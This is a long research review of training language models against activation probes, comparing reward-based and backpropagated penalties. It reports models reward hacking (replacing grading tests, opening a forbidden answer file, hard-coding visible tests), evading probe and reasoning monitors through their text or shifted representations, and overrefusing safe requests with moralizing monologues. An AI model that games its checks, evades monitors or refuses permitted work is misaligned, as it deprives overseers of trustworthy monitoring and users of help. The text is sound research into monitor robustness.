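A probe can be very accurate on a model's usual answers and still be a bad reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 1, 49% are wrong and score 0, and the last 1% are wrong but score 2 because of a quirk of style. A correct answer outscores a wrong one in 98% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.98.

In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

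| Round | Correct | Wrong with the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 78% | 12% |
| 4 | 47% | 52% |
| 6 | 11% | 89% |

Training works well at first because ordinary wrong answers are by far the most common mistake. Later the quirk dominates, and by round 6 the probe ranks nearly every wrong answer above every correct one, although the activations for any given text have not changed. Someone who measured AUROC only on the trained model's own answers might blame the representation for what is actually a change in the mix of answers.

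Yeung and Ramaswamy got a similar result when they used their correctness probe as the reward. Choosing the best of 16 answers with the probe raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, but training on it as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The collapse came at step 40. When training started from a checkpoint saved before the reinforcement learning on correct arithmetic, accuracy collapsed immediately and fell by 22 points. They attribute both failures to features of style and structure that were correlated with correctness in the probe's training data.

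The reward training may also have changed how the model uses the probe direction. Before the training, the researchers added multiples of this direction to the model's activations and compared the effect on accuracy with that of a random direction. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.02, which they treated as no effect. After the training, the difference was +0.08, and they concluded that optimization had made the direction partly causal. This is weak evidence, because +0.08 is barely larger in magnitude than the −0.07 they had treated as no effect.

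This is student work on a very small model, and the students didn't repeat the reward experiment on their larger one, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The small model also often wrote several answers in one rollout, which the larger one almost never did, so the failure might not carry over. Even in the small model, the students prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact arithmetic check, so that a wrong answer earned little however high its probe score, but the probe is much less necessary where such a check exists.

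The sycophancy project had a milder version of the problem. In a further run, the reward subtracted both the other model's deference grade and the original model's projection onto the sycophancy direction. The projection fell by 2.76, more than one standard deviation of its values before training. The deference grade fell by 1.69 points out of 100, which is indistinguishable from no change. Penalizing that grade alone had lowered it by 4.4 and 7.5 points in two earlier runs. The effects are small and the combined run used one seed, but the score again improved far more than the behavior.

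Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested whether patterned mistakes are the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests that graded it. When they penalized rollouts flagged by a probe, most runs still exploited the loophole. They then built artificial monitors that used the true labels but gave the wrong verdict at random 10% or 30% of the time. These suppressed the cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Training can exploit a probe's mistakes because they recur on the same kind of text, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

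### Harmless answers that nobody wants

The harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues show that training on an accurate harm score can still produce a bad chatbot. In their longest runs with a frozen copy, 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the models gave almost no useful help with harmful requests. The original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85 on both models. But the answers had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralizing monologues or strings of refusals. Asked for a defamatory article, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and condemned illegal activities. The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests.

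The only reward in these runs was the harmfulness score, with a penalty for straying from the original model's predictions, so nothing favored a short refusal over a long one. Adding up token scores may even favor length, because every extra harmless token with a negative score lowers the total. Fel and colleagues conclude that a frozen copy removes the pressure on the representation but not on the text, and that a limit on length or on the distance from the original model is needed to restrain the pressure on the text.

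The choice of probe affects what the model learns to write. Fel and colleagues tested this by forcing answers to open compliantly and grading the rest for harmfulness. The grade was 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama when the difference of means supplied the reward, but between 0.31 and 0.44 with fitted probes, even though all the scores came from a frozen copy. Some of the models trained on fitted probes refused well enough when they could choose their own opening, so they had probably learned to begin with a refusal more than to avoid harmful content.

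Training also works better when it penalizes the tokens responsible for the harm. The best results came when each token's update counted the harm scores of only the next 1 to 10 tokens. With a horizon of about 100 tokens, training spread the penalty over the whole opening, and the grade after a forced opening rose to between 0.33 and 0.47. The original probe's accuracy was about the same at every horizon.

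### A plain penalty can still shift the representation

Changes in the text explain most or all of what went wrong in the failures described so far. Wong and colleagues found that the representation can shift too, even when the probe's score is used in training only as a penalty on the reward. Their probe read the activations of the model being trained, which they consider the realistic setup for large training runs.

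They separated the two effects by running the new text through both models. If the original model's activations get a low score, the text itself evades the probe. If the trained model's activations score lower than the original model's on the same text, the representation has moved. In the penalized runs, the text changed first. The representation moved later, once cheating was common, and the probe's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) ended up 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original. Earlier studies that deliberately trained models to evade monitors also found that reinforcement learning can sometimes produce such shifts.

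This doesn't contradict the derivation, which covers only changes that leave all text the same. When the activations come from the model being trained, a shift in them that happens to lower the score of cheating answers raises the reward for those answers in the next update. Training then reinforces the answers and any weights they share with the shift. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it.

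One comparison suggests that learning to cheat doesn't by itself shift the representation. When Wong and colleagues dropped the flagged rollouts from training instead of penalizing them, some runs still learned to cheat, through text that the probe missed, but the representation didn't shift. Across their probe runs, a larger penalty relative to the rest of the reward was weakly correlated with a larger shift (r = −0.24, where a negative value means more evasion).

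Light penalties failed to stop the cheating, so weakening the penalty isn't an easy fix. The heaviest penalties led some runs to write only incorrect programs. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty grew in proportion to the probe's score and weighed twice as much as correctness.

A better probe reduced the cheating but only partly prevented the representation from shifting. Wong and colleagues trained one on examples of this loophole from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, which mainly fix the order of the training problems, the model neither cheated nor shifted its representation. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed most of the cheating, but its score on the same text was 0.32 lower for the trained model than for the original. A developer who looked only at behavior would have judged many of those runs a success, even though the probe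 had become less reliable for monitoring the finished model.

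## Experiments that change only the gradient route

A plain reward penalty can already shift the representation, so Fel and colleagues tested how much more it shifts when the gradient also runs through the score. They used a puzzle with a forbidden answer file and a set of harmful requests. In both settings, the original probe lost far more accuracy when the gradient ran through the score than when the score was used only as a reward. The puzzle runs come closest to changing only the gradient. Some of the harmfulness runs also differ in other ways, so their results on behavior are harder to interpret than their results on the probe.

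### A puzzle with a forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on a version of the Countdown puzzle in which the model reads some numbers from one file and combines them into a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A second file contains the exact target, but the prompt forbids opening it. The model can also do well without opening that file, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. A correct answer on attempt n earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 on the first try and 0.85 on the fourth. Failure earns nothing.

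To detect peeking, they fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on rollouts from the untrained model. It separates the tokens that open forbidden tool calls from those that open permitted ones. Some runs used a difference of means instead, taken from synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to programming tasks. The penalty entered training in three ways:

- The model being trained computed the score, and the code detached it.
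- The model being trained computed the score, and the gradient flowed through it.
- A frozen model computed the score from the text of the rollouts, using a concept direction of its own.

They ran each method with three seeds, for 150 updates of 512 rollouts.

Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of rollouts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty along a random direction made no difference, and discarding the rollouts that peeked worked in only one of three seeds. But every penalty based on a real concept direction suppressed peeking within about ten updates, whether or not the gradient flowed through the score, and these models solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

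It mattered a lot for the original probe. Every ten updates, Fel and colleagues ran the same held-out rollouts, generated by the untrained model, through the current weights and applied the original probe. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden calls and on permitted calls. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training | Original probe at update 150 | Refitted linear probe |
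|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Gradient through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Other concept penalties | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The old probe lost about ten points even when no gradient flowed through the score, so training on the puzzle evidently moves the activations somewhat. When the gradient did flow through the score, the probe lost roughly another thirty points.

Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so a drop in all the scores could account for part of this. A probe that labels everything permitted gets 0.5 even if it still ranks the forbidden calls highest. But the change wasn't only a uniform shift, because that wouldn't change a refitted probe's direction, and here the direction turned further with the gradient than without it.

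The direct term could have weakened the pressure on behavior by lowering the scores of peeking rollouts, as in the earlier worked example. It probably had little time to do so here, because peeking was almost gone after ten updates. For most of the 150 updates, the model had already stopped cheating, but the direct term could still change how it represented the calls it did make.

Fel and colleagues also tested the trained models on 512 chess puzzles, although none had been trained on chess. A forbidden file again held the answer, and the untrained model opened it in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. Training on Countdown without a penalty raised peeking on chess to 99%, while every model trained with a concept penalty peeked in at most 0.4% of episodes. Honest solving reached 48% to 60% when the model being trained had supplied its own scores and 71% when the frozen model had supplied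 them. The penalty's effect on peeking carried over to chess whether or not the gradient had flowed through the score.

The frozen scorer in the chess experiment was Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the model being trained. The higher chess result may have come from that size difference, so it isn't clear evidence for freezing the scorer. The comparison between the attached and detached scores doesn't have this problem.

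### Harmful requests

The second comparison used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusal direction removed, both of which readily answer harmful requests. For the direct route, Fel and colleagues used the method from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, including its training data, loss at layer 19 and penalty for changing benign answers. For the reward route, they used the same probe's score as a reward. These runs lasted 50 updates, each on 32 harmful prompts.

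Before training, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on 1,000 held-out answers. Backpropagating through the probe lowered this to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe after each update. When they used the same probe's score as a reward instead, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. Training without a harm penalty left it at 0.87.

A new linear probe, fitted after training on the direct route, reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the model still represented harmfulness in a form a linear probe could find. But moving an old probe to another layer wouldn't have helped much, because probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward. After 400 updates on Mistral, the one at layer 19 ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

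These results are consistent with the claim in Libon and colleagues' title that monitorability survives. Libon and colleagues also fitted new probes after training, and got AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 on the two chatbots. They found that a probe they never refitted fails early on because the scores of harmful and benign answers fall together, until the harmful ones drop below the threshold. A shift shared by both groups doesn't change AUROC, so the fall in AUROC that Fel and colleagues measured means the old probe had also lost much of its ability to rank the answers.

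### Harmfulness and refusals

To compare behavior, Fel and colleagues chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of the original model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too readily. They graded harmfulness with StrongREJECT, both with and without forcing the model to begin its response compliantly.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | With forced opening | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
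|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, direct route | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, untrained | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, direct route | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The reward runs changed behavior more and damaged the probe less, so the amount of behavioral change can't explain the probe's failure. Results from two other methods that train only on the text support this conclusion. One trained the model on pairs of more and less harmful answers, and the other trained it to imitate the least harmful of several samples. Both kept the original probe at 0.86 or 0.87, although they reduced harmfulness less than the frozen-copy reward did.

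At similar harmfulness, the reward runs refused less. The direct route seems better at avoiding needless refusals in the table, but the checkpoints there aren't equally harmless. At the penalty strength that Libon and colleagues used, 50 updates with a refitted probe reduced harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of the safe prompts. With the frozen-copy reward, Mistral reached harmfulness of 0.09 or lower at every strength from 0.25 to 4 while still meeting the 80% requirement.

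The 80% requirement also makes the reward runs look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used those same prompts to choose the checkpoint. The reward-trained Mistral answered only 67% of the safe prompts that were not used for this choice.

Refusals, off-topic answers and garbled text can all receive a low harmfulness grade, and they satisfy the loss equally well. Libon and colleagues found that their models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests at the selected checkpoints. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, their Llama model said that a "bomb" in cooking is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled.

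The table can't show which route is better for behavior, because the readout changes along with the route. The direct runs use a fitted linear probe, while the reward runs use a difference of means. When Fel and colleagues used fitted probes on the frozen copy as rewards, harmfulness after a forced opening was at least 0.31, worse than the direct route's 0.21. They had chosen the training settings to suit the difference of means, so this result may understate how well fitted probes can work as rewards. Still, much of the reward route's apparent advantage probably comes from the readout.

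### Adding only the direct term

Even in the comparison that keeps the same probe, changing to the reward route removes the direct term and also adds a policy gradient, because the direct loss used here doesn't contain one.

Fel and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the only change was adding the direct loss. They began with a loss computed from the difference of means on a frozen copy of the model. Its gradient reaches the trained model only through the token probabilities, so it changes what the model writes. They then added the direct loss by applying the initial probe, which they never refitted, to the trained model's own activations and letting the gradient through.

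| Training | Mistral, original probe's AUROC | Llama, original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output loss only | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Output loss plus direct term | 0.67 | 0.74 |

This comparison isolates the gradient route better than the other harmfulness comparisons, because both runs put pressure on the output. But the second run adds a penalty as well as a gradient path, and any penalty of that size might have damaged the probe. The earlier runs make that explanation unlikely, since 50 updates with the probe's score as the only reward lowered the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.03. A third run could test the explanation by adding the same probe's score as a reward, with no gradient through it.

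The direct loss damaged the original probe less here than it did alone, when the probe lost at least 0.23. One possible reason is that the output loss quickly makes the answers harmless, which leaves less for the direct loss to change. The output-loss runs were also slightly shorter, at 40 updates.

### Why the concept direction can rotate without breaking the probe

Rotation of the concept direction does not explain the probe's failure, because the angles are too similar between conditions. On Mistral, the difference of means turned by up to 62 degrees on the direct route and 50 degrees with the frozen-copy reward. In Countdown, the refitted probe turned by about 58 degrees when the gradient flowed through the score and by 41 to 49 degrees when it didn't. A difference of about ten degrees is small compared with the difference in accuracy.

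How well an old probe v separates two groups depends on the gap between their average scores and on the spread of scores within each group. If Δ is the current difference of means, the gap is v·Δ. Call the gap divided by the spread d. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a number. An AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to d ≈ 1.59.

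Suppose v and Δ start out parallel, and Δ then turns by 50 degrees while the spread stays the same. The turn can happen in two ways:

- Training adds a new difference between the groups at right angles to v. The gap v·Δ doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.87.
- Δ keeps its length and swings away from v. The gap shrinks by a factor of cos 50° ≈ 0.64, and the AUROC falls to about 0.77.

The 0.84 measured on Mistral with the frozen-copy reward corresponds to d ≈ 1.41, a loss of 12%. In this simplified picture, most of the rotation came from the new difference, which the old probe ignores. On the direct route, even the best result of 0.64 corresponds to d ≈ 0.51, a loss of 68%. A 62-degree rotation at constant length would reduce d by only 53%, so either the gap must have shrunk for another reason or the spread along v must have grown. The gap should shrink if the gradient pushes the activations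 of harmful answers along v itself.

The calculation is rough because a fitted probe usually isn't parallel to Δ. Fel and colleagues show that a least-squares probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the activations vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe, as described earlier, away from directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons.

A refitted probe can therefore rotate because this unrelated variation has changed, even if the concept hasn't moved. The probes that Libon and colleagues kept updating rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and linear probes could still detect the concept afterward.

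### What else could explain the difference

Fel and colleagues ran each harmfulness setting with only one seed, but they varied the penalty strength widely, and the results of the two routes don't overlap. The original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 on the direct route at every strength they tried, and between 0.81 and 0.86 with the reward from the frozen copy. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap across two models, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Wong and colleagues, who used ten seeds and up to 400 steps, found that a reward penalty alone could lower a probe's scores on unchanged text, so short runs with one seed may understate the damage from the reward route.

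The two routes may also have applied different amounts of optimization pressure. In the harmfulness runs, Fel and colleagues set the reward's strength so that the size of its gradient at the first update was a fixed multiple of the direct gradient's size. This puts the strengths on a common scale, but gradients of the same size can have different effects. Much of the reward's gradient is sampling noise that averages out over many updates, so the direct route may have damaged the probe more partly because its updates kept pointing in the same direction.

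The reward was strong enough to change behavior quickly. With the frozen copy, harmfulness fell below 0.05 within 10 updates on Mistral and 20 on Llama. But this doesn't measure how strongly the reward acted on the representation. The two losses also have different shapes. A token stops contributing to the direct loss once it scores below −1, whereas lower scores still increase the reward.

In Countdown, the strength of the direct term depends on how the code implements the penalty. The penalty uses scores standardized within a group of 32 rollouts. These scores always sum to zero, so differentiating their unweighted sum gives no gradient. The direct term is nonzero only if the code treats the group's mean and standard deviation as constants or gives the rollouts unequal weights. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to match this choice, because the same penalty could produce a strong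 direct term or almost none.

Goodfire's commercial stake also matters, because the comparison favors the approach that its chief scientist had proposed. The paper does include results that are awkward for the company, such as the extra refusals and the useless answers in long runs. Fel and colleagues also tried many strengths of the competing method, published their code and thanked Lena Libon, who helped develop that method, for reading the manuscript. An easy first check for independent groups would be to fit a probe on the original models and test it on the trained models that Libon and colleagues have released.

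### A matched experiment

A fuller test would use the same starting weights, prompts, fixed probe and formula for turning the probe's score into a penalty in every run. The model being trained would compute the score, and a separate comparison would use a frozen copy instead. The test would have four versions: no penalty, the policy gradient alone, the direct term alone, and both together. Comparing the policy gradient alone with both together would isolate what the direct term adds when the model is already under pressure to change its text.

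Each version would need several seeds and penalty strengths. Comparing models at equal harmfulness, and at equal distance from the original model's predictions, would be fairer than comparing them after an equal number of updates. Researchers should report both the original probe's AUROC and the share of harmful answers it catches at its old threshold, because either can fall without the other.

Another control would help explain how the effects of a detailed gradient differ from those of a single number. Researchers could backpropagate through a random direction and scale that gradient to match the size of the probe's. If the original probe failed just as badly, the cause would be the strength of direct updates to the activations in general. If the probe kept working, the damage would depend on aiming those updates at it.

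## Training methods that lie between the two routes

Some training methods use a probe's score to rank answers, to teach a second readout, or to judge reasoning that never becomes text. We can classify most of them by holding the text fixed and checking whether the update contains ∇_θ q(z_θ(x,y)), the derivative of that text's score with respect to the encoder's weights. If it does, the method includes the direct route, whatever else it includes. If it doesn't, the optimizer gets no gradient for lowering the score of the same text. This derivative is the second term in Fel and colleagues' gradient, and detaching the score removes it.

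In the earlier toy example, the probe with v = (2, 0) and b = −4 scores the average harmful answer, (3, 1), at 2 and the average benign answer, (1, 1), at −2. A probe with v = (2, 5) and b = −9 gives the same two scores. Used as rewards, the two probes have the same effect on these answers, because training receives only the scores. Backpropagation also uses the derivative, so it pushes the activations against (2, 0) with the first probe and against (2, 5) with the second.

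### Preference training on answers ranked by a probe

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe to choose the pairs. They sampled five answers per prompt from the untrained model, then took the answer with the lowest toxicity score as y⁺ and the one with the highest as y⁻. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where

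m = β · [ log(π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ]

Here π_ref is the model before DPO training and β is a constant. The probe's score determines which answer becomes y⁺ and which becomes y⁻, but it does not appear in the loss, so a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same effect as if the scores were 0.51 and 0.49. The gradient raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. DPO on probe-ranked answers therefore belongs with the reward route, as do imitating the best-scoring of several samples and discarding the rollouts that a probe flags.

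Using stored text as the answers doesn't introduce the direct term, because the loss acts on the probability of the text and not on its activations. The model produced all the scores before its training began, so later changes in the encoder can't alter the ranking.

Wehner and Fritz compared this method with one that backpropagates through the probe and is therefore the direct route, applied to fixed text. In the second method, they fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability to the loss. They froze the probe but let the encoder change, so that the model could learn from unfiltered data without becoming more toxic.

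Both experiments had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic online comments. A text classifier graded the responses to 100 held-out comments. The untrained model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of them.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, original probes used in training | AUROC, original probes held out | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ranked by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
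| DPO, ranked by one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ranked by ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe penalty | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probe penalties | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

DPO on probe-ranked answers reduced toxicity by more than a third, and the probes that ranked them still worked almost as well as before, as expected from the test. More surprisingly, the held-out probes did worse after DPO with a text classifier, which used no probe in training, than after probe-based DPO. Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based DPO rewards the model for keeping the features the probe detects, because the model has to distinguish answers that the probe scored differently. But in both cases the loss contains only text and its probabilities, so any such incentive could come only from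 the choice of pairs.

Noise is at least as plausible an explanation. The results come from one seed, and the refitted probes did worse than the old ones after classifier-based DPO, although a probe fitted on enough new data should normally do at least as well. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, preference training on text barely changed the original probe's AUROC.

The fine-tuning results are weak evidence about the direct route because the penalty barely changed behavior. The drop from 38% to 35% is three responses out of 100, and another run without the penalty ended at 40%. When Wehner and Fritz varied the penalty's strength from 1 to 1,000 with ten probes, toxicity stayed between 32% and 42%, with no consistent trend.

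The original probe's AUROC also fell by only about 0.03, far less than in the direct-route runs on harmful requests. The penalty averages the activations of all the tokens in a batch before applying the probe, which may explain the small drop. The gradient pushes every token's activation by the same amount against v, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to lower all the scores together, which doesn't affect AUROC. Wehner and Fritz also suspect that the scores fell together, and expect a lower threshold to restore most of the probe's accuracy.

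These DPO and fine-tuning experiments can't be used to compare the two routes, because DPO trained the model toward less toxic answers while fine-tuning trained it to reproduce toxic comments.

### Penalizing the activations and the reward together

A training objective can include both routes explicitly. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems that showed the model one test and held back the others. The model could earn the reward by hard-coding the expected answer to the visible test. A probe at layer 29 estimated the probability q that a solution was hard-coded. Zhou and Tao added α·q to the loss, backpropagated the gradient into the encoder, and also subtracted α·q from the reward.

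The probe's score was about 10⁻⁹ at every recorded step. Yet in all three runs, 95% to 97% of the final answers passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, compared with 98% in a run without a monitor.

Training had no time to cause this result, although it looks like severe representation distortion. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, where its AUROC was 0.775. During training, however, the software first appended a fixed exchange, in which the model is asked whether it responded truthfully and replies "Yes", and applied the probe to the last token of the exchange. The score there was almost zero from the start, so the reward penalty hardly differed between rollouts. The direct term was almost zero too, because a logistic probe's slope is q(1 − q), where q is the score.

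In effect, the model trained without a monitor, as Zhou and Tao acknowledge, so we can't learn from the experiment what a working probe would do through both routes. When they applied the probe at the end of the code in the finished models, its average score was between 0.58 and 0.68. If they had applied it there during training, there would at least have been something to penalize.

The other two monitors entered training only through the reward. They cut off the model's reasoning early, had it answer several times from that point, and measured how often it already gave its final answer. Settling on an answer early can be a sign of cheating, because a model that copies a test result doesn't need to work it out. The median score ended at zero in all six runs, but in three of them the models cheated on 88% to 94% of answers. Those models evaded the monitors through their text, which the reward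 route allows, by opening with generic planning and producing the cheating answer later.

Zhou and Tao set α to 1 for every monitor and warn that equal coefficients don't mean equal optimization pressure, since the penalties have different units and reach the weights by different paths. The same problem arises within the probe's objective. Suppose four rollouts earn the same task reward and have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Doubling α doubles the direct term but leaves the policy gradient unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Raising a shared α can therefore shift the balance toward the direct route. Measuring what each route contributes requires separate coefficients and runs with each one set to zero.

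### A value head that shares the encoder

Some reinforcement-learning methods, including the widely used PPO, train a value head along with the model, a small readout that predicts, partway through an answer, what reward the answer will earn. Training uses this prediction as a baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, so it needs no value head.

If the value head reads the same activations as the probe, detaching the probe's score no longer keeps every score-related gradient out of the encoder. The head learns to predict the reward R by minimizing c·(V(z) − R)², where V(z) is its prediction and c is a coefficient. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) uses c = 0.5 in a PPO baseline. When the head and the policy share an encoder, this loss also changes the activations.

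But the gradient reduces the error in predicting the score, not the score itself. Suppose a harmful answer scores 2, so R = −2, and the value head reads the activation along −v. If the head predicts −1, its loss pushes the prediction down, which moves the activation along +v and raises the harmfulness score. If it predicts −3, the loss moves the activation the other way and lowers the score. Once the predictions are right on average, these pushes roughly cancel.

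By the test, this is still the reward route, because the update contains the derivative of V, not q, and its sign depends on the prediction error. Such training would probably make the concept easier to read from the activations, perhaps earlier in the answer, because the head has to predict harm that hasn't been written yet. The original probe could still become less accurate if the head reads harm along a different direction and the encoder adapts to it. These predictions are inferred from the loss, not from experiments. Researchers could test them by detaching the activations before they enter the value head and comparing the original probe's AUROC with and without this change.

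### Relaxed sampling

The reward route needs a policy gradient because sampling a word is a discrete choice, and backpropagation can't pass through it. Relaxed sampling replaces the choice with a mixture. The Gumbel-softmax, the usual method, adds random noise g_i to the model's raw score ℓ_i for each token i and computes

ỹ_i = exp((ℓ_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ℓ_j + g_j)/τ)

The weights ỹ_i sum to one, and the next step receives the average of the token embeddings with these weights. Lowering the temperature τ brings the mixture closer to a single token. With two tokens whose noisy scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. A "straight-through" version uses the token with the largest weight when it generates text and the mixture only when it computes the gradient.

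Nel used this to backpropagate a reward through the generated words. Qwen3-4B continued film reviews, and a reward model estimated how positive the result was. The reward model was a separate, frozen Qwen3-4B with a small trained classifier on top, in effect a nonlinear probe on a frozen model. The straight-through version reached an average reward of 0.76 on test prompts, compared with 0.62 for a plain policy gradient and 0.51 for PPO. Nel graded the results with the same reward model used in training. The relaxed run also moved much further from the original model's predictions than the plain policy gradient did, so some of the gain may come from text that the classifier mistakenly scores too high.

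The gradient runs through the readout, and replacing the readout with another that gives the same scores would change the update. But a separate frozen model computes the score, so there is no direct term. The gradient shows which words would change the score, but not how the trained encoder could represent those words differently.

The closest evidence of how this affects a probe comes from the output loss of Fel and colleagues, which also worked through a frozen copy and lowered the original probe's AUROC only slightly. The pressure on the text may differ, because a gradient that identifies which words lower the score could find a probe's blind spots faster than random sampling does. Nel's experiment doesn't test this.

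If the probe reads the trained model itself, relaxed sampling brings back the direct term unless the code blocks it. The activation z depends on the weights both through the words generated so far and through the encoder that processes them, and ordinary backpropagation follows both paths. The code can keep only the first path by scoring the mixture with a frozen copy of the model and letting the gradient pass through the copy's inputs. Nel's method requires the scoring model and the generating model to share a vocabulary, and a frozen copy always has the same vocabulary as the original.

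### Reasoning in continuous activations

All the methods so far produce text, which can be held fixed. Some newer models do part of their reasoning without text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. This "continuous thought" is both an activation that a probe can read and a reasoning step that influences the answer. Backpropagation can pass through the whole chain, so penalizing a probe's score on the thoughts changes the reasoning and its representation at once.

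The reward route, by contrast, is hard to apply to Coconut because its thoughts are deterministic given the prompt and weights. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) points out that repeated rollouts therefore contain identical thoughts, so a group of rollouts provides no different thoughts to compare. Its method varies the thoughts by randomly switching off parts of the network. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes other methods that add Gaussian noise to each thought and treat the noisy thought as a sampled action.

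Gaussian noise nearly removes the distinction between the routes. Let l be the thought the model computes and l̂ = l + σε the noisy version it uses, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient of the log-density of l̂ with respect to l is (l̂ − l)/σ², so reinforcement learning moves l toward the noisy versions that received above-average rewards.

Take l = (3, 1), the original toy probe and noise of ±0.1 in each coordinate:

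| Noise | Probe score | Advantage | Advantage × noise / 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2.2 | −0.2 | (−2, −2) |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 2.2 | −0.2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | (−2, 2) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 1.8 | 0.2 | (−2, −2) |

The average of the last column is (−2, 0), which equals −v. The code detached every score, but the update still pushes the thought in the same direction as backpropagation through the probe. For Gaussian noise and a linear probe that reads the noisy thought, this equality holds on average. With a curved probe, the update follows the probe's slope averaged over the noise.

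Freezing the reader wouldn't remove this push, because the thought is now part of what the trained model passes to it. If later steps don't use a direction that the probe reads, training on the reward alone can lower the score by moving the thought along that direction, without changing the answer. With ordinary text, the policy gradient has no slope along such a direction.

Other designs keep more of the separation. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) notes that raw hidden states have no usable probability density, so its version of GRPO compares probabilities only at text positions. *LanteRn* (2026), which mixes text with latent reasoning about images, also applies the GRPO objective only to text tokens. Gradients reach the weights that produce the latent states only through those states' effect on later text. A change to the latent states that leaves the probability of all later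 text unchanged gets no gradient, just as in an ordinary model.

In another group of methods, the model reasons in mixtures of word embeddings, which ties its thoughts to the vocabulary. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) samples these mixtures with the Gumbel-softmax and assigns credit to the token probabilities. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to the mixed embeddings and gets its best results by switching back to ordinary words after training. Developers can then read the deployed model's reasoning, although a probe fitted on the mixtures might not transfer to words.

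Developers may well want to train on probes in these models, because they can't read the reasoning directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that Ramjee (2026) detected misaligned reasoning by probing a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor, even when its output looked aligned. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, used a readout of latent thoughts as a reward. Their classifier used Huginn-3.5B's latent thoughts to predict whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC near 1 on simple arithmetic problems and around 0.8 on programming. Selecting among sampled thoughts with this classifier raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32.6% to 38.5%.

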